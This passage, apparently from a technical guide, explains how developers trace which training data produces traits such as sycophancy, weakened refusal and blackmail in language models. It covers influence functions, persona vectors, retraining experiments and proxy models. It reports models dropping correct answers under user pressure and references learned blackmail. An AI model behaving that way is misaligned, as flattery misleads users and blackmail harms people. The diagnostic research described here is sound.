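When other data can also produce the trait, adding the suspected data S is a better test than removing it, but training on a small selected set can exaggerate the trait. In *Concept Influence* (2026), training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest attribution scores sometimes made models substantially more "evil" than training on the full mixture. Adding S to a fixed amount of neutral data, at roughly its share of the real training mixture, gives a more realistic estimate of its effect.

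Replacing examples usually produces the largest changes, which makes the results easy to misread. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting examples, giving them extra weight and rewriting their responses. It applied each change to the same 2.5% of a fine-tuning set, the examples that an attribution score had linked most strongly to a behaviour. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Without any of these changes, the model scored 84.1%.

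| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double their weight | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Rewrite the responses to encourage refusal | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite the responses to discourage refusal | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Replacing the responses in the selected examples with ones that discourage refusal lowered the score by 42.5 points. Doing the same to random examples lowered it by 21 points, so about half of the effect came from the content of the new responses, regardless of which examples were changed. On another test of harmful requests, the score fell by almost the same amount in both cases, from 79.2% to 33.4% with the selected examples and 34.6% with random ones. A replacement experiment therefore needs a random set for comparison. The replacements should also be ordinary responses from another model, because responses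 written to teach the opposite trait could suppress the original trait even if the original examples didn't contribute to it.

Dose tests, which vary the amount of suspected data, help distinguish redundancy, where many different subsets can cause a trait, from an effect that grows with the amount of data. Google DeepMind's team replaced random fractions of Olmo's responses with Gemini's. Date confusion rose smoothly with the fraction replaced, which is evidence against a single all-or-nothing trigger. Blackmail needed fewer Gemini responses than date confusion did, as expected if blackmail is redundant in this way.

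Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on a model's tendency to decline questions that have no known answer, varying the weight of their selected examples. The behaviour did not consistently strengthen with more weight or weaken with less. A developer who sees no dose response should check whether the lowest dose was already enough to produce the full trait. This requires a run with none of the suspected data and nothing similar in the rest of the training data.

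## Cutting the cost of each answer

Testing one suspected source by removing it, adding it, replacing its responses and varying its amount can easily take dozens of training runs, but a developer can often avoid many of them. Comparing existing checkpoints suggests which training stage to vary, scoring the data shortens the list of sources to test, and smaller or shorter runs can replace some of the full ones.

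### Finding the training stage

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training. Measuring the trait in each checkpoint requires no training and can help researchers avoid searching the wrong stage's data. Three studies from 2026 measured sycophancy this way.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models developers trained from it. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter. They then calculated the lead, which is the log-odds of the model's own answer against the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the claim reduced the lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a push of 3 can change the answer when the lead is 2 but not when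 it is 6.

Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. A post-trained model can therefore switch less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Base models and their post-trained versions also weighed different claims similarly. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons, such as a professor's claim against an unreliable stranger's, and the same claim carried more weight before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases.

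In another test, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of confidence, while most released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence. The stage responsible varied by model. In Tulu 3, the SFT checkpoint abandoned correct answers most often and DPO lowered the rate, but in Olmo 2 the rate rose at every stage of post-training.

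In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, a verdict that some action was wrong or acceptable, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user said something neutral. The neutral control matters because the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at the end of its first pretraining stage, dropped the verdict 46% of the time without any pressure.

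For that model, the extra effect of the user's opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture. For Apertus 8B, another open model, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, it typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others.

Yang and colleagues compared SFT with preference training in three model families. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when given increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the Perez test measures agreement with the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures flattering or evasive advice.

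| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
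| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Olmo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came from reinforcement learning after DPO, so neither the SFT data nor the preference data explains it.

All three studies found some form of sycophancy before preference training. Their results seem to conflict on whether base models give way in conversation, but they applied different kinds of pressure. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, whereas Huang and Cai named the opposite verdict and the SycEval rebuttals included justifications and citations. When Yao and colleagues had the user name another answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half the time. The Olmo 3 "base" model had also been trained on instruction data already.

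### Why a stage is not a cause

Each new training stage changes the data and the objective, and starts from a model that earlier data has already shaped. A difference between checkpoints could come from any or all of these. Huang and Cai acknowledge that training duration and model size also vary in their comparisons.

Retraining can separate some of these causes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up a correct answer under 11 kinds of challenge. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. They then ran several variants of the preference stage, starting from the SFT checkpoint. In about half of the original preference pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

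| Training after SFT | Rate of giving way |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 32% |
| DPO on only the pairs from the two Qwen models | 35% |
| The same, with preferred and rejected responses swapped | 0.6% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | Below 22% |

Swapping the responses changes neither the text nor the objective, so the direction of the preference caused the difference between 35% and 0.6%. The SFT run suggests that the objective matters too, though it also leaves out the rejected responses. To test the effect of order, which none of these runs does, the developer would have to train on the same preference data before the SFT data in one run and after it in another.

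Comparing training stages can be misleading because the effect of preference training can depend on the responses it uses. Tulu 3's released DPO checkpoint is slightly less sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' result. But when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and had the two Qwen models write the responses, DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophancy.

The stage comparisons for Olmo 3 also depend on the test. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32% in one study but only from 60.5% to 63.8% on SycEval. The higher starting point on SycEval doesn't explain the difference, because the increases in log-odds are also far apart, at 1.24 and 0.14. The developer should therefore compare stages using the same prompts as the planned experiment. Reserving a few runs for sources from earlier stages is also worthwhile, since the effect of the preference data may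 depend on those sources.

### Scoring the data with influence functions

Once the developer has chosen a stage, they can use attribution scores to help decide which sources to test. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Suppose training minimizes the average loss, and example z gets a small extra weight ε. The minimum then moves, and the model's parameters change by about −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which records how the loss on z changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. If φ is a number that measures the trait, such as the log-probability of a sycophantic answer, then

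influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In a model with one parameter, let ∇φ = 3, H = 2 and ∇L(z) = −0.4. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. With 1,000 training examples, deleting z means ε = −1/1,000, so φ would fall by 0.0006. To score a source, the developer adds up the influences of its examples, which assumes that deleting them together changes φ by the sum of their separate effects.

A language model has billions of parameters, so a gradient has billions of entries and the full Hessian is far too large to store. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can store each layer's gradient as two smaller matrices. For a 512-token example and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. With projections that compress the gradients further, the software can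 score data for models of up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs.

### Probes, persona vectors and Concept Influence

An influence function has to be computed for specific test answers, and it may give high scores to training examples that merely share their wording. An approach that takes less compute is to find a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. One way is to train a probe to tell sycophantic from ordinary answers and use its weights as v. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes another way, which is to generate responses with and without the trait and subtract the average activations of those without it from the average of those with it. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should make the trait stronger, which helps confirm that the vector represents the trait.

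To score a training example, the developer compares the activations for its response y with those for the response y′ that the model would have written itself:

projection difference = v · [activations(y) − activations(y′)]

A large positive value means that training would pull the model towards the trait. Leaving out y′ gives a faster score called a vector filter, but that score is high even for examples that match what the model already does, and the model would learn little from those.

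Concept Influence combines the two approaches. It uses the influence formula but replaces φ with the activation along v, so it estimates how an example would change the model's internal representation of the trait. The paper of the same name derives the projection difference as an approximation to this, by treating the Hessian and other matrices in the formula as identity matrices. It also reports the time to score 1,000 examples:

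| Score | What it needs besides the model and the data | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Test answers, approximate Hessian | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Test answers, trait direction, approximate Hessian | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Trait direction, the model's own responses | 142 |
| Vector filter | Trait direction | 57 |

These times exclude approximating the Hessian. At these speeds, scoring all 2.15 million SFT prompts for the Olmo 3 chat model would take 29 days with influence functions and 34 hours with a vector filter. Ranking sources requires only a sample from each, and with at most 500 examples from each of the 22 datasets, influence functions would take about three and a half hours and a vector filter about ten minutes.

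### Where the scores go wrong

Anthropic tested the projection difference on real chatbot conversations. Models fine-tuned on high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed it. Some requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, which few people would have guessed. Scores that take little compute are less reliable when the training data is very different from the test. In *Concept Influence*, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the mathematics mistakes that made a model more "evil", and gradient-based methods did better.

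Yang and colleagues ranked whole datasets by their average projection onto a sycophancy direction. In all three model families, the top four were SFT datasets. However, the high-scoring examples tended to contain words like "glad" and "fun", so the score may partly measure cheerfulness. The ranking for Olmo 3 is especially doubtful, because adding the direction to the model's activations barely made it more sycophantic. A developer using that ranking would have started with the SFT data, yet Blank and colleagues' retraining shows that the preference data matters a great deal for at least one form of sycophancy.

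Reading the preference data wouldn't have helped much either. Blank and colleagues had a language model check for agreement with the user, and found it in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones.

Redundancy is a problem for attribution scores as well as for retraining. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. With one document per fact, the gradient-based method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

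One cause is that the usual loss gives little weight to words the model already predicts well. If the model assigns probability p to the next word, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% probability contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues removed that factor and averaged only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 points. They tested facts, though, and a trait that runs through every response may not have a few decisive words.

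Even a perfect influence score would measure only the effect of a small change to the full training set. If any one of ten sources is enough to cause a trait, all ten will tend to score near zero, as they would in a leave-one-out experiment. Luo and colleagues also cite several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data.

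### Using scores to plan the experiment

Scores are good enough to decide what to test and in what order. The developer can bundle sources with the same expected sign for group screening, and give the highest-scoring sources the columns least correlated with the others. The developer should still test a few low-scoring sources separately. If one of them has a large effect, the scores are unreliable for that trait.

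Scores can also help create sources when a dataset has no useful labels. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, grouped Olmo 3's preference pairs by the concepts a model's activations represented, and looked for concepts more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. This predicted 90% of the variance in how DPO changed the concepts across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes limited to one kind of prompt. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which promotes a product based on the method, adds that sycophancy hardly changed overall but rose on nonsensical physics questions. A developer could treat each group of pairs as a source and retrain without it.

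A more formal option is to turn the score into a prior guess. If the guess is g with standard deviation u, and retraining gives an effect e with standard error s, the combined estimate is

(g/u² + e/s²) ÷ (1/u² + 1/s²)

Suppose the scores suggest that role-play data adds 6 points, give or take 6, but its measured effect is zero. If the measurement's standard error is 6 points, the combined estimate is 3. With the 16-run design's standard error of 1.5, it is 0.4, so the score barely affects the estimate when the retraining data is good. Scores aren't in percentage points, and converting them requires a few sources whose effects the developer has already measured. Without those, it is better to use the scores only for planning.

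### Adapters and smaller models

Training a LoRA is the least drastic way to reduce the resources a run needs. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, but every example still has to pass through the whole model in both directions, so it removes at most about a third of the arithmetic. *Concept Influence* retrained with LoRA for a single pass over the data and did not test whether the same examples matter under full training. Rosser and Lee's LoRA model, which often failed to give a usable answer, suggests that they might not.

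Training a smaller model saves far more compute. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets, and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest one. Agreement was high on all six tests for a 57-million-parameter model, which took 175 times less compute than the largest. The 40-million-parameter model took 370 times less, but agreement was poor on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

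The ten datasets differed a lot, so agreement was easier to reach than it would be for mixtures that differ in one source. The largest model was also tiny by current standards. Still, the result is encouraging for experiments on loss, and it fits the evidence from RegMix and from Siboni and Rostami's fine-tuning runs. Small models could predict the large model's loss even on tests where their own accuracy was no better than guessing, which is especially useful.

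### Shorter runs and repeated data

Shortening a run can change which mixture works best, because a small source repeats fewer times. Suppose the full run has 1.6 billion tokens and a quarter of them come from a source with 100 million, so the model trains on that source four times. A run one sixteenth as long, with the same proportions, covers only a quarter of the source and repeats none of it. The source then looks better than it will in the full run, where much of its share is repetition.

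The remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. If the developer keeps one sixteenth of its documents, or 6.25 million tokens, the short run repeats them four times too. In general, for a run of T tokens, a share h and a source of n tokens,

repetitions = T·h/n

and dividing both T and n by the same number leaves this unchanged.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy in *Repetition Mismatch* by mixing 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text. They estimated the best mixture from runs one sixteenth as long as the full run, then compared the estimate with the true best mixture. The table gives the error in the estimated share of web text.

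| Model size | Ordinary short runs | Short runs with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 points | 55 points |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 |

Matching made the prediction worse for the smallest model but much better for all the others. Extrapolating from ordinary runs of two lengths also worked fairly well, with an error of 9 points for the largest model, though the two lengths together added up to 19% of the full run's tokens.

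The best mixture can also shift with model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a formula that predicts this shift and is fitted only to small runs. In its tests, the mixture adjusted with this formula did better at the larger scale than the mixture that was best for small models. Neither study measured traits, but the same problem could easily affect them. For example, a small set of safety examples might teach refusal in the full run, which repeats them several times, but have little effect in a short run.

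### Traits that small models lack

Models that agree on loss can still disagree on a trait, because loss is an average over all words, whereas a trait may depend on a few of them. A small model may also show too little of the trait to attribute to any source. In Blank and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B gave way to the user 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A developer who used the smaller model as a proxy might conclude that no source causes sycophancy.

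A small model may show little change partly because its starting rate is low. In the seven-source example, adding source A without B raises the rate from 10% to 22%, an increase of 0.93 in log-odds. The same increase in log-odds would raise a small model's rate from 1% to only 2.5%. Measuring the log-probability of a prepared sycophantic answer could make the effect visible, as measuring loss did for Khaddaj and colleagues. But no measure will help if the trait depends on an ability the small model lacks, such as working out what the user wants to hear.

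A released model of the right size isn't necessarily a good substitute either. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make the released 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 give in to pressure. Using its own DPO checkpoint as the predictor removed 85% of the error left after accounting for how models answered without pressure. Using a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models that give in at the same average rate may still do so on different questions.

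A few full-size runs are therefore essential. A sensible check is a factorial experiment that includes or leaves out each of three sources: the two that the proxy runs found most harmful and one that they found harmless. With all other sources always present, this takes eight runs and estimates each effect with a standard error of 2.1 points. The apparently harmless source is needed because testing only the two that looked harmful can't reveal a cause that the proxy runs missed. Correlating proxy and full-size rates is less informative, because with four pairs of runs, two unrelated sets of results would have a correlation above 0.9 about 5% of the time.

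### Splitting the budget

If the check goes well, the developer can combine proxy runs with full runs. Let c be the cost of a proxy run as a fraction of a full one, and let σ_p and σ_f be their respective run noise. Let τ be the typical difference between a source's true effect in the proxy and at full size. If proxy effects are consistently too small, the developer should first scale them up, which also increases σ_p.

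In a balanced design with n runs, the variance of a main effect is 4σ²/n. The estimate from n_p proxy runs therefore has a variance of τ² + 4σ_p²/n_p as a guide to the full-size effect, and the estimate from n_f full runs has a variance of 4σ_f²/n_f. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

1/variance = 1/(τ² + 4σ_p²/n_p) + n_f/(4σ_f²)

Each full run adds the same amount to this sum. Each proxy run adds less than the one before, because no number of proxy runs reduces τ. The best split is where both kinds of run add the same amount per unit of cost:

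n_p = 4σ_p(σ_f/√c − σ_p)/τ²

The rest of the budget goes to full runs. Suppose both kinds of run have a noise of 3 points, a proxy run uses one sixteenth as much compute as a full run, and τ is 1.5 points. The formula gives 4 × 3 × (12 − 3)/2.25 = 48 proxy runs, which use as much compute as three full runs. If the budget is enough for 19 full runs, 16 remain, which is enough for the resolution IV design.

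| Full runs | Proxy runs | Standard error of a main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 1.38 points |
| 16 | 48 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 176 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 304 | 1.54 |

Reaching 1.13 points without proxies would take 28 full runs, so the split saves about a third of the compute. If τ were 6 points, the formula would give only three proxy runs, too few to be worthwhile. If τ were below about 0.6, the whole budget should go to proxies.

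τ is usually unknown, but the developer can estimate it by comparing the two sets of effects and subtracting the part of the disagreement that noise explains. In this example, noise alone would produce an average squared difference of 0.75 + 2.25 = 3. If the observed figure is 5.25, then τ² is 2.25 and τ is 1.5. But with seven sources, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 4.3 points. It is safer to report the full-size estimates separately as well, because the standard error can be small even when the proxy is poor.
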